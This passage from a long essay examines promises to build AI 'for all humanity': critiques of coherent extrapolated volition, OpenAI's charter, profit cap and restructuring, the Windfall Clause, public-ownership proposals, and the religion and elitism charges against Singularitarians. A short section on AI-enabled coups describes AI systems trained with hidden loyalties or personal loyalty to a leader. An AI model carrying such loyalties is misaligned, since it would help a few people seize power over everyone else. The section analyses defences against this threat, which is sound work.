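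The dispute has continued in work on present-day AI. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people's preferences often damage their own societies, so AI needs a non-negotiable floor. They want AI to aim at competence while respecting factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. This floor would not reliably protect Yudkowsky's 20 percent. Kazeev and Phan define the rule of law mainly by whether authorities apply rules predictably and to everyone, and a law that lets every citizen torture artificial minds could pass that test. A floor has to include the right that people are likely to violate, so somebody again has to choose that right.

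Yudkowsky later gave some ground. Arbital describes a procedure in which the people who contributed to the project get a veto:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and works out the result.
2. It extrapolates the contributors' wishes, weighted by how much each contributed, and asks only whether that result is too horrible to allow.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again from everyone, but leaves out the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
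4. The contributors' extrapolated wishes approve or reject the second result. If they reject it, the AI shuts down.

There are three possible endings, so the veto gives the contributors at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as three attempts. The veto is a sensible protection against the worst outcomes, but it gives up strict equality. It also helps the 20 percent only if the contributors' extrapolated wishes favor them.

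A small minority can also be dangerous to everyone else, depending on how the AI combines wishes. Bostrom had proposed a model in which delegates bargain in a parliament, and if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator at random. Thomas Cederborg saw what was wrong with this. Suppose 99 percent of people would create a world worth +1 to the others, and 1 percent would create a hell worth −100. The expected value of a random dictator is then

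0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Getting nothing is worth 0 to the 99 percent, so they would do better to hand over all the world's resources in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed in a note added in 2023, writing that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

### Whether the wishes would agree

CEV does nothing unless people's extrapolated wishes overlap. Yudkowsky thought they would overlap more than present opinions do, because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or on hatreds that people would rather not have.

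Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, call this kind of assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and reject it. They point to studies in which disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. In their view, societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, so AI designers should ask how people with different values can live together. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites wars and trade disputes as overwhelming evidence that humanity has no coherent objective.

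Yudkowsky never denied that people disagree now, as wars show. The studies of persistent disagreement are better evidence that disagreement would last, though none of them tested people with centuries to think. His proposal also doesn't require everyone to arrive at a single ethics, and he thought it quite unlikely that a grand unifying theory existed. Arbital gives the example of people who agree that they don't want a superintelligence to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. CEV should prevent the superintelligence from turning them into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If CEV found no agreement even about the paperclips, Yudkowsky would suspect that what people want had been badly defined.

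This answers the claim that CEV requires complete agreement. But many questions fall between paperclips and pizza, such as whether parents may redesign their children or who gets to settle other galaxies. If wishes don't cohere on these, CEV leaves them open, and people will have to decide them through the kinds of institutions that Leibo and colleagues describe. The comparison with physics is also doubtful here. Physicists trust the evidence because the electron has a mass to discover, but there may be no common answer for people with different values to find.

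*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly criticises the story of the al-Qaeda programmers for assuming that fundamentalists and an atheist would discover a shared volition. In the story, though, they agree only on a method. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It aims to help many different people and groups with the goals they have.

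### Animals, future people and digital minds

Everyone alive would count, including infants and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. Animals, the dead, future people and digital minds would count only indirectly, if living people's extrapolated wishes included concern for them.

Arbital defends extrapolating only humans by arguing that if animals deserve protection, wiser humans will realise this and protect them. Building animals into the procedure would make a possible mistake permanent, and nobody knows what an extrapolated wasp would want. But the same argument would justify extrapolating only the project's contributors, since they too might come to care about everyone else. Yudkowsky saw this problem and answered that people can object to a project that excludes them and withdraw their support, while animals can't.

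That reason depends on who has the power to object, which is hard to reconcile with his including infants and uncontacted tribes, who can't object either. He included them partly because they will live in the resulting future and partly because ignoring them seemed cruel, and both reasons also apply to animals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that a procedure based only on humans might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. He also noted that it is unclear exactly who counts among "all humans", for instance whether embryos or people with severe dementia do.

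Counting every mind creates a different danger. If each new digital mind got an equal vote, whoever owned enough computers could run ten billion copies of himself and outvote everyone alive. Protecting such minds from harm without giving all of them votes would be safer, but the programmers would have to write in that protection as another right.

### The power to choose the method

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that any method of adding up wishes could be neutral. In February 2004, three months before the CEV paper, his *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) proposed giving an AI the principle "maximize happiness, growth and choice". He did not trust humanity's wishes about itself. For example, he wanted to keep belief in God out of AI, although most people think such belief is good. Yudkowsky objected to all such principles because their authors had no plan for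 what to do if they were wrong. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (Goertzel, 2005) called Yudkowsky's kind of idea "highly science-fictional".

*Coherent Aggregated Volition* (Goertzel, 2010) proposed a simpler version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that dropped the extrapolation and started from the goals and beliefs people actually have. The AI would search for one set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and as similar as possible, on average, to everyone's own. Goertzel thought programmers could already test this on simple artificial agents. The result would reflect more of humanity's faults than CEV would, but it could change as people changed.

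Goertzel pointed out that "on average" can mean many things. Suppose plan A matches the wishes of four people by 90 percent and a fifth person's by 10 percent, while plan B matches everyone's by 70 percent. The ordinary average favours A, by 74 to 70. If the AI averages the square roots and then squares the result, A scores 68 and B wins. The five people's wishes don't determine which average to use, yet the choice affects what happens to the fifth person. Goertzel later worried that readers took "aggregated" to mean "averaged". According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he renamed the idea in 2012 and described it as blending different values into something new, which is more appealing than averaging but even less exact.

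He suspected that CEV would have as many settings if anyone wrote it out precisely. He had also seen how much the order of steps can matter. In experiments with a reasoning program, he repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even though there was a consistent set much closer to it.

Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choices would make a huge difference. He wrote that a bird chirping outside their window might do the same, and that the programmers should just avoid choosing to suit themselves. This is good advice for honest programmers, but dishonest ones could hide their preferences among defensible technical settings. The limit of three attempts would not prevent this, because it applies only to choices made after seeing a result.

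### Hypothetical wishes and consent

Even if an extrapolation perfectly predicted what people would agree to, they would not actually have agreed to it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made this objection to Rawls in the 1970s, writing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

Goertzel illustrated the problem with a version of the example in which Fred wants to marry Susie rather than murder Steve. The AI discovers that Susie reminds Fred of his mother and that a wiser Fred would be disgusted by the match, so it concludes that he doesn't really want her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that treated him this way. He thought that part of what makes Fred human is finding out for himself that he loves Susie for the wrong reasons.

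CEV would probably leave Fred's marriage alone, since it is supposed to act only on broad agreement and to avoid managing individual lives. Yudkowsky also denied that its conclusions had any moral authority. People who disagreed would have no duty to change their minds, though the AI would act anyway.

Doctors face a similar problem with an unconscious patient. They can't ask what the patient wants, so they act on what the patient would probably want, and they must stop guessing once the patient wakes up. Emergency measures against extinction might be justified in the same way if there were no time to consult anyone. A permanent change to how everybody lives is harder to justify, since most of the people it affects can be asked what they want.

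### What everyone would get

Of the three things "for all humanity" can mean, CEV comes closest to an equal say for everyone. It would give every living person's extrapolated wishes the same starting weight, which neither the Principles nor the 2001 design promised. But that say would belong to a hypothetical version of each person, and a large majority could take it away.

Under CEV, the builders would also be subject to the same outcome as everyone else. They would have no special role once the AI was running, and Yudkowsky accepted that he might turn out to be in a minority whose deepest beliefs everyone else rejected. As the 80 percent case shows, CEV does not guarantee that everyone benefits. The contributors' veto would make a terrible outcome less likely, but it would give some people more say than others.

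Arbital calls CEV far too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence. It suggests that a project should start with an AI that carries out limited tasks, use it to remove the immediate danger from other AIs, and then try CEV with a second AI. Everyone else would have to trust the people who controlled the first AI to keep their promise to build the second.

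## Promises by AI companies to benefit all humanity

Under Arbital's plan, everyone outside the project would have to trust the people running the first AI to keep a promise. Most people now have to trust a few AI companies in roughly the same way. The best-known promise comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Some of OpenAI's founders became interested in AGI through the Singularitarian movement, but it is harder to show that they took the promise from the movement.

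### From the Singularity Summit to OpenAI

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the London AI laboratory DeepMind, spoke at the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, a Summit backer, and Thiel's fund became DeepMind's first large investor. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky had inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Google bought the company in 2014.

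Hagey traces OpenAI partly to the same circle. Thiel discussed DeepMind's progress with Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested creating a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. OpenAI started that December with Musk and Altman as co-chairs, and Thiel was among the donors who together committed $1 billion.

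Altman acknowledged Yudkowsky's influence in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted to stop work on AGI, but his tweet agrees with Hagey's account.

The evidence that the ideal came from the movement is weaker. Many charities and companies say they want to benefit humanity, so similar wording proves little. The most likely route is through Bostrom, the former Extropian list member, whose book *Superintelligence* Altman recommended on his blog in early 2015. Yudkowsky's influence inside OpenAI mostly concerned the dangers of AI, and people can share his beliefs about safety without having any view on how to share the profits. The Decoder reports that in 2023 Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had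 "programmed half the people in your company", referring to their beliefs about AI safety.

### The wording of the promises

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He argued that because everyone shares the risk, everyone should share the gains. He hoped that researchers would adopt the principle voluntarily and that it might later become law. In January 2017, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for AI. The last repeats Bostrom's almost word for word, but adds that the benefit should go to all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Hassabis and Musk both signed the principles, which were not legally binding.

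When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, it said its goal was to advance AI in the way most likely "to benefit humanity as a whole", free from any need to make money. The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the copy that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the announcement, that phrase ends with "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The original wording allowed OpenAI to withhold a dangerous system. Within weeks, Elon Musk agreed when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told him by email that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science.

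OpenAI's founders promised to benefit everyone without giving anyone a say in what the benefit would be. The philosopher Patrick Lin asked at the time who would define the good outcome (quoted in Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2015).

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. It also promised not to enable uses of AGI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". In the Charter's most unusual clause, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This promise would remove some of the motive to race, but OpenAI itself decides which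 rivals qualify and could always say that none does.

In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He proposed that companies first make AI systems reliably pursue what people "collectively really want over the long-term", then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. The first step sounds like CEV, and the second sounds like Kurzweil because Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity. Altman did not say how to work out what people collectively want, but called for a public conversation about it.

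In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) went further and wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not just by AI laboratories. He also reserved the right to change the principles. The Decoder objects that he contrasts control by a few companies with access for everyone and leaves out a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. OpenAI could give everyone access and still be the company they all depend on.

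| Statement | What it offers | Who could enforce it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common good principle and Asilomar | Shared benefit | Nobody | Building superintelligence for one company or country |
| OpenAI's 2015 announcement | Shared benefit | Attorneys general, as far as it matches the nonprofit's legal purpose | Using the nonprofit's assets for private gain |
| OpenAI's Charter | Shared benefit | The nonprofit's board and, indirectly, attorneys general | Helping a few people gain undue power, or racing a qualifying rival |
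| "The Gentle Singularity" | Shared benefit, with some hope of equal say | Nobody | Keeping the best systems for a few |
| *Our principles* | Shared benefit and a limited form of equal say | Nobody | Settling key questions without a democratic process |

None of these statements requires a shared fate, in which the builders give up any advantage that would protect them if things went badly for everyone else. Yudkowsky's principles of 2000, by contrast, required a shared fate but expressed only a hope of shared benefit.

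### The profit cap

OpenAI's founders soon decided that donations would not pay for the computers they needed. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with a limit on what investors and employees could earn. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors also had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

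The cap was a serious attempt to plan for a Singularity. It would cost investors nothing if OpenAI became an ordinary success, but if OpenAI captured a large part of the world economy, they would give up nearly all returns beyond their caps. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also defended the cap as a safeguard, arguing that shareholders with no limit on their gains might want to release something catastrophically dangerous.

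OpenAI's limit on investors' profits was looser than it looked. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the company negotiated caps with each investor, and newspapers reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though OpenAI did not confirm this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 after twenty.

### The Windfall Clause

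A profit cap applies only to the company that adopts it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a commitment that any AI company could sign, promising in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could have produced them. Bostrom had suggested something similar in 2014, with a threshold of perhaps a trillion dollars a year.

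What the company owes depends on its profits as a share of world output, and works like income tax brackets:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output
- 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output
- 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent
- 50 percent of profits above 10 percent

O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (in 2010 dollars). The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion. The table extends their example to other levels of profit and divides the amount owed among ten billion people, about as many as the United Nations expects in 2060.

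| Profits as share of world output | Profits | Donation | Share of profits donated | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.7 trillion | $24 billion | 0.9% | $2 |
| 1.9% | $5 trillion | $488 billion | 9.8% | $49 |
| 10% | $26.8 trillion | $4.8 trillion | 18% | $485 |
| 50% | $134 trillion | $58 trillion | 44% | $5,845 |

A donation of $49 a year would matter a great deal to someone in extreme poverty but hardly at all to most other people. In the last row, everyone gets an amount that is enough to live on in many countries. But the company still keeps $75.5 trillion, or 28 percent of world output, which is slightly more than the United States' share today. The clause therefore gives everyone a benefit but barely changes the distribution of power.

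O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies should sign early, while the promise is cheap. For a company with a 1 percent chance in 2019 of reaching such profits by 2060, they estimate the present cost of the promise at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They discount future payments at roughly 10 percent a year, though at exactly 10 percent the cost is closer to $1 billion. They compare the promise to share options, which cost a company little when it grants them but may turn out to be worth billions.

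The clause is fragile because of the same thing that makes companies willing to sign it, which is that they probably won't have to pay. A company that does have to pay could save hundreds of billions of dollars by finding a loophole. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that clever accounting might defeat the clause and that a contract can't do much about a company that simply ignores it. A company with a tenth of the world's output might also be hard to take to court.

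Critics ask why governments should not just tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a windfall clause needs one company's consent, while a tax needs a political majority, and, more convincingly, that governments rarely spend much of their tax revenue on foreigners. *Democratising AI* (2023) also raises the concern that taxes may not be enough if one laboratory makes monopoly profits, and presents the clause as a middle way.

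### What replaced the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no control over the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, objected. After nearly a year of negotiation, OpenAI completed a different plan in October 2025.

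The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. In place of its claim to all profits above the caps, it received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's *Our structure* says Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors hold 47 percent. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so such a rise would put its value above $5 trillion if it issued no new shares.

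Let K be the most that all investors and employees together could have received under the caps, and V the total that OpenAI eventually pays out. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would have received V − K once V exceeded K. Under the new rules, it receives 0.26V. This leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier shareholding and its warrant, whose size OpenAI has not published. The two amounts are equal when V is about 1.35K.

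| Total payout V | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to K | 0% | 26% |
| 1.35K | 26% | 26% |
| 2K | 50% | 26% |
| 10K | 90% | 26% |
| 100K | 99% | 26% |

The restructuring that removed OpenAI's cap on investor profits leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is merely successful, but probably much worse off if OpenAI comes to dominate AGI, which is the case the founders designed the cap for. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes Altman explaining that the cap made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but that he now expected there to be many. If competition does keep profits ordinary, the cap would rarely have applied, so investors gain from its removal mainly if Altman's prediction is wrong.

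In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the Foundation would first commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. That is a very large sum for a charity, but the Foundation's whole $130 billion stake comes to only about $16 for each person alive.

### Who can sue on behalf of humanity

Charities usually have beneficiaries too numerous or loosely defined to go to court, so American law lets a state's attorney general represent them. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, elected by the voters of a state of about one million people, therefore legally represents the world's eight billion people as OpenAI's beneficiaries.

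Jennings and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta did obtain real concessions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) binds OpenAI to several terms:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it changes the mission or gives up the Foundation's control.
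- A San Francisco court settles disputes.

On other matters, such as prices or lobbying, the directors may weigh profit against the mission. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' group Not For Private Gain, judges the result far better than the first proposal but worse than the old structure. OpenAI dropped its earlier commitment that the nonprofit would govern AGI. The company must publish the Charter as its guiding principles, but it left the clause about helping a rival out of its certificate of incorporation, which would have made the clause binding. The critics also worry that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed.

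The weakest point in the nonprofit's control is probably that almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they mostly supervise themselves. The critic Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. Its board appears to have attempted to do so when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors who had removed him left.

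Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had also reworded its mission six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the last change removed every mention of safety. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal.

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce the original promise by suing in 2024. He accused Altman of having stolen a charity. According to Ruwitch (2026), a victory could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion and led to Altman's removal. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the case ended before the jurors could consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

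Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August 2026, reports that Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal, but had not yet done so. His remaining claims concern competition between OpenAI, Microsoft and his own company xAI, and the judge has appointed a mediator. No court has decided whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, and the next phase of the case is unlikely to settle that question.

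### Public funds and open investment

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and some politicians now want the public to get shares without buying them. OpenAI itself proposed a public wealth fund in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger one. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent of the big AI companies' stock, paid in shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published by his office, Sanders argues that voting shares and board seats would let the government block decisions that hurt citizens. His proposal is the only one here with a substantial element of equal say, though only for Americans and only through their government.

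*OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that investors had last valued OpenAI at $852 billion and its rival Anthropic at $965 billion. Half of the two companies would be worth about $900 billion, or roughly $2,700 for each American. If Americans chose to share it with everyone in the world, each person would get about $110, but the bill does not ask them to do so.

Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* objects that all such plans leave the shares with the government instead of the people. Universal Asset Owners' investor newsletter, *The State Buys In*, argues that a government that owns part of an AI company may become reluctant to tax or regulate it. This objection is stronger against a small stake that the company offers voluntarily than against one large enough to give the government control.

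In a 2025 working paper on "open global investment", Bostrom proposed that ordinary companies develop AGI and that people and governments everywhere be free to buy their shares. Foreigners who owned part of the winning company would have less to fear from its success, which would reduce the motive to race. He considered this more inclusive than a secret national project, and it probably is. But people without savings, including most of the world's poor, would own no shares unless somebody gave them some. Shareholders' rights would also depend on the country where the company is based, whose government could seize the company in an emergency.

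### When a small group takes power

The promises are meant above all to exclude a future in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else. OpenAI's founders worried about this from the beginning. In September 2017, when Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Hassabis might create one, and they told him it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk himself could create one.

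Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could help a person or small group seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in 2025. Would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same jobs could remove this check in three ways. The head of a state or company might order the systems to be loyal to him personally. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into the systems that would remain when governments and armies adopted them. Or a small group might have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and cyberattack.

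Sharing profits would not prevent such a coup. The new ruler could still pay everything the Windfall Clause requires, and the Foundation could keep its 26 percent stake. Courts could not enforce the companies' promises after a successful coup, because the ruler would control the courts. The power to halt a release may also miss the most dangerous case, in which people inside a company use a model for months without releasing it. The Foundation's committee also oversees development, but it could only intervene if it knew what was happening.

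To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train their AI systems to refuse to help with one, let outsiders inspect those systems for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to the most powerful capabilities. These measures would give inspectors something specific to check under OpenAI's promise not to "unduly concentrate power". They would also require the company to let outsiders examine its most valuable secrets while competing with rivals that might not do the same.

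## The charges of religion and elitism

Critics of the Singularitarians, and more recently of the AI companies, have argued that belief in the Singularity is a religion. They have also argued that the people who promise to benefit "all humanity" are a small, privileged group that mistakes its own wishes for everyone's.

### The rapture for nerds

The best-known phrase for the charge of religion comes from *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, in which a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Protestants believe that at the Rapture, Christ will lift the faithful to heaven and leave everyone else behind.

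The science journalist John Horgan took up the phrase in June 2008, in an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He called the Singularity a religious vision and told engineers to work on real problems such as poverty and climate change. He also argued that nobody would copy a mind into a computer any time soon, because neuroscientists didn't know how the brain encodes information. This was a good objection to Kurzweil's plan to build AI by scanning the brain, but engineers have since built very capable systems without doing that.

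Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, worked out the comparison in detail. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation from the world, longing for a new, heavenly world, and new, purified bodies to live in there. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) traced the same pattern through the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men complain of bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect people to escape by moving their minds into machines, and even expect the dead to return as simulations.

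Kurzweil plans to bring back his late father. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), reports that he keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that tiny robots will collect from his own brain.

| Feature | In apocalyptic religion | Among Singularitarians | Does it bear on whether the forecast is true? |
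|---|---|---|---|
| A coming break in history | God ends the present age | Machines surpass human intelligence | No |
| A saved community | The faithful | Everyone, or only those who upload in time | No, though it matters morally |
| Victory over death | Resurrection in a glorified body | Uploading, or an end to ageing | No |
| Certainty | God has already decided | Exponential growth that no war or depression stops | Yes, if it makes people ignore contrary evidence |
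| A date within the believer's lifetime | The end is near | 2045, for Kurzweil | Yes, if hope chose the date |

A forecast can resemble a religious promise and still be correct. People prayed for centuries to be spared from smallpox, and vaccination eventually eradicated it.

### What the resemblance proves

Geraci thinks the resemblance matters whether or not the predictions are plausible, because religious hopes affect what the public expects of robots and what governments fund. He doesn't claim that the resemblance makes the predictions false. He found that 30 percent of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed had read at least one book of this kind. Kurzweil also spoke to Congress in support of a 2003 law on nanotechnology research. But many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed such ideas before.

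Horgan later called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that psychoanalysing people never works for forecasting facts, since some people would be escapist whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming.

He was right about the forecast but wrong to dismiss people's motives entirely. Most readers can't check the technical arguments and have to decide how far to trust the people making them. Suppose you give the Singularity a 20 percent chance and then learn that many clever people expect it. If you think they would be four times as likely to expect it if it were coming than if it weren't, your estimate should rise to 50 percent. If you then discover that they would expect it either way, because they long to live forever,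 their opinion is no longer evidence, and your estimate should return to 20 percent rather than fall to zero.

In Kushner's *When Humans & Machines Merge*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier makes a more testable accusation. He calls the Singularity a new religion and says that fanatics always expect the end of time in their own lifetime. Kurzweil fits the description fairly well, since he was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the general claim on 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. If forecasters had picked dates they hoped to live to see, the dates should cluster just before each forecaster's expected death, and they didn't. But more than a third of the forecasts put AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. That pattern is a reason to distrust the dates, though it doesn't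 point to a fear of death. Armstrong and Sotala worked at institutes close to the movement, so they had some interest in the result.

Yudkowsky tried to keep magic and fate out of the movement. Under the principle of Ultratechnology, he told anyone who saw the Singularity as humanity's moral destiny to keep quiet about it. He reasoned that the Singularity wasn't fated, because it would happen only if people built the technology. The principle excludes supernatural causes, which are much of what people usually mean by religion, but it can't guarantee that members reason well about natural ones.

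Kurzweil appealed to data. He wrote on page 370 of *The Singularity Is Near* that being a Singularitarian is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding", as quoted in a study guide from Oregon State University. According to Geraci, Kurzweil refers to the need for a new religion on page 374.

Kurzweil's data make his predictions easier to refute than a prophet's. The price of computing has fallen more slowly than his calculation for 2045 requires. Yet The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes him as more confident than before, and quotes him on humanity's "millennia-long march toward the Singularity". Because Kurzweil has kept the date despite this problem with his calculation, he deserves some of the suspicion that Horgan directed at the whole movement.

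Yudkowsky and his colleagues, however, came to expect disaster, and escapism can't easily explain a prediction that everyone will die. Apocalyptic religion has always included terror as well as paradise, so a critic could still call the prediction religious. But a theory that explains hope and dread equally well doesn't predict which of them people will feel. The better evidence against blind faith is that Yudkowsky publicly gave up his belief that intelligence brings goodness, on which his early optimism had depended.

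The movement may still have functioned like a religion for some members. In the Principles, Yudkowsky wrote that he could look any suffering person in the eye, without the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country, because he was working to end all suffering. Geraci borrows a definition of religion as people working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism fits this definition, but the definition is so broad that much science fiction might fit it too.

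### Who took part and who paid

The best figures on membership come from James Hughes, the sociologist whose charge of elitism Yudkowsky rejected in 2002. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, describes the transhumanists' base as affluent, educated, male and American. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007, members on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians combined by two to one. In 2007, about two thirds of members were atheists, agnostics or otherwise secular, and more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human effort rather than from God.

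These surveys covered transhumanists in general, only a minority of whom shared the Singularitarians' belief that the Singularity would come by 2050. Nobody seems to have surveyed the Singularitarians separately.

Money and control were more concentrated than membership. Hughes names Peter Thiel, the libertarian investor who paid for the Summits, as the Singularity Institute's principal backer. Hughes, who belonged to the losing side, also reports that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned for control of the Association's board and pushed out the left. Singularity University was selective as well as expensive. According to Geraci, more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme.

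Hughes claims that most Singularitarians expected to be among the lucky few who merge with superintelligence while others stay behind. His main evidence is the roboticist Moravec, who wrote that beings that fail to keep up are likely to be eaten. But one person's books can't show what most Singularitarians believed.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the most ambitious version of the elitism charge. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and four related outlooks:

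- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading minds through space
- rationalism, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking
- effective altruism, which uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises the case. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

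1. Eugenicists in Britain and America wanted to improve the human stock, and they ranked people by race, class and ability.
2. Transhumanism grew out of eugenics, and the other ideologies share its roots and many of its members.
3. These ideologies motivate much of the effort to build AGI.
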